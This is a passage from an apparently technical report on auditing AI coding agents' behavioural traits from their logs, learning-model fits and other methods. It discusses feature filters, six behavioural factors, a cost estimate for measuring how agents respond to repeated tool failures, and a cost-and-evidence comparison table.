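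- Stability: the researchers split the runs of each model on each task into random halves, and correlate the averages of the two halves. After a correction for the smaller samples, the result must reach 0.7. This left 179 of the 318 features.
- Consistency: models that score high on one task should also score high on others. The correlation, averaged over all pairs of tasks, must reach 0.3, about the highest level that personality research usually finds in people. This left 118.
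- Differences between models: at least 10% of the remaining variation between runs must come from which model is running. This left 79.

The researchers then grouped features that rise and fall together into six factors. The names sound like personality traits but mean something narrower:

| Factor | What a model with a high score does |
|---|---|
| Planful | States its next step almost every time |
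| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Uses words like "we", "you" and "please" |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words like "always" |

These factors have little to do with how models describe themselves in a personality questionnaire, so an auditor shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of how it reacts to failure. The correlation between the energetic factor and self-reported extraversion was 0.07. That figure alone is weak evidence, because its p-value of 0.58 implies about 64 models and a 95% interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.31, which includes the 0.30 typical of people. But none of the other pairs that should match did clearly better, and the largest of those correlations, 0.20, was in the wrong direction.

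The labels are a weak point. On 56 steps that a person also labelled, agreement between the person and gpt-oss-120b was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steps that evaluate a result, agreement was slightly below chance. The filters can't catch consistent labelling errors. If a labeller always mislabels as planning a phrase that one model uses often, the resulting feature will still be stable, consistent and different between models. The language features don't depend on these labels.

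The factors also haven't been used to forecast anything. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one task each time, and nearly always found similar factors. This shows that the structure doesn't depend on any one task, but they didn't predict how a model would behave on the omitted task. The planful factor correlated with success at 0.38, which could just mean that newer models both plan more and succeed more often.

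None of the features counts what an agent does after a tool fails. An auditor with access to the coding agent's logs could measure its switching rate in its actual harness with a short script, since most failed calls leave an error code. But a new agent has no logs, and long strings of failures are rare. If a tool fails on 2% of calls and the failures are independent, three in a row will begin only about eight times in a million calls. Real outages last longer, so logs will contain more strings than that, but these may have occurred during unusually hard jobs or when the agent had no other tool.

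### What a fitted learning rate would score

It is fair to judge α− by the three filters because they test whether it behaves like a trait of the agent. No published study seems to have applied them to a fitted learning rate, but the earlier results and some arithmetic give an idea of whether α− would pass.

Suppose the true α− differs between agents with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the estimate from a single run has an error of 0.2. The stability score would be about 0.88 with 30 runs per agent, which passes easily, but 0.56 with five runs, which fails. The share of variation between agents, which the third filter tests, would be 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²), or 20%, which passes. If short runs raised the error above 0.3, that share would fall below 10%, and α− would fail the filter even though the agents really differ. The auditor can fix both problems with more or longer runs.

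More data can't make α− consistent across tasks. If agents were like the people tested by Eckstein, Master and colleagues, whose α− didn't carry over from the coin game to the button game, α− would fail on consistency. The results in *Learn2Play Bench* are also discouraging, because the language models' learning slopes changed order when only the surface details changed. But the two punishment measures from the Iowa and card-sorting tasks ranked five language models in nearly the same order. α− seems more likely than not to miss the 0.3 mark across very different tasks, but it could quite possibly reach it across tasks that share the same kind of failure.

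Finding out would cost only about $1,800, including reasoning, if 30 agents each played three games, with 30 runs of 100 choices per game. With that many agents, a correlation of 0.3 between two games would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.60, so only a clear pass or a clear failure would be informative. The researchers should also apply the same filters to the plain rate of switching after a failure, because if that rate passes and α− doesn't, the learning model has made the measurement worse.

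### The methods side by side

The costs in this table are for one agent, at the prices assumed earlier, and leave out most of the labour. The figure for the logs assumes about 12,000 labelled steps at 5,000 tokens each. None of the methods has yet forecast when an agent will stop using a failing tool.

| Method | Access | Cost | Interpretability | Breadth | Evidence of forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
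| Fitted learning model | The agent's choices in a game | $134 for 20,000 choices with reasoning | High if the checks pass, since each number has a formula | One kind of choice | Predicts new choices in the same game; weak between games in people |
| Inspection of internals | Open weights | $288 for a day on four GPUs, plus weeks of labour | Shows which signals contribute, but not how many failures the agent will accept | One task at a time | Changing a signal changes choices in the same task |
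| Learning benchmark | The agent in its harness | $420 to $550 | Low, because one slope mixes several skills | 20 games | Slopes rank models differently when details change |
| Questions with a middle band | Text answers | About $45 for 28 propensities | A clear scale, if the bands are right | Wide, but without learning from feedback | Rating the questions adds about 0.02 to AUROC |
| Varied surroundings and shortcuts | The agent in a test environment | About $170 for 168 runs | Shows the effect of each change, not the reason for it | Behaviours chosen by the designers | Goals and conflicts usually have the same effect in different settings; untested in real use |
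| Agent logs | Records of past runs | About $120 for labelling; almost nothing for counting retries | Counts are clear, factor names are loose | The widest, covering real harnesses and many tasks | Factors reappear without any one task; no forecast of new behaviour |
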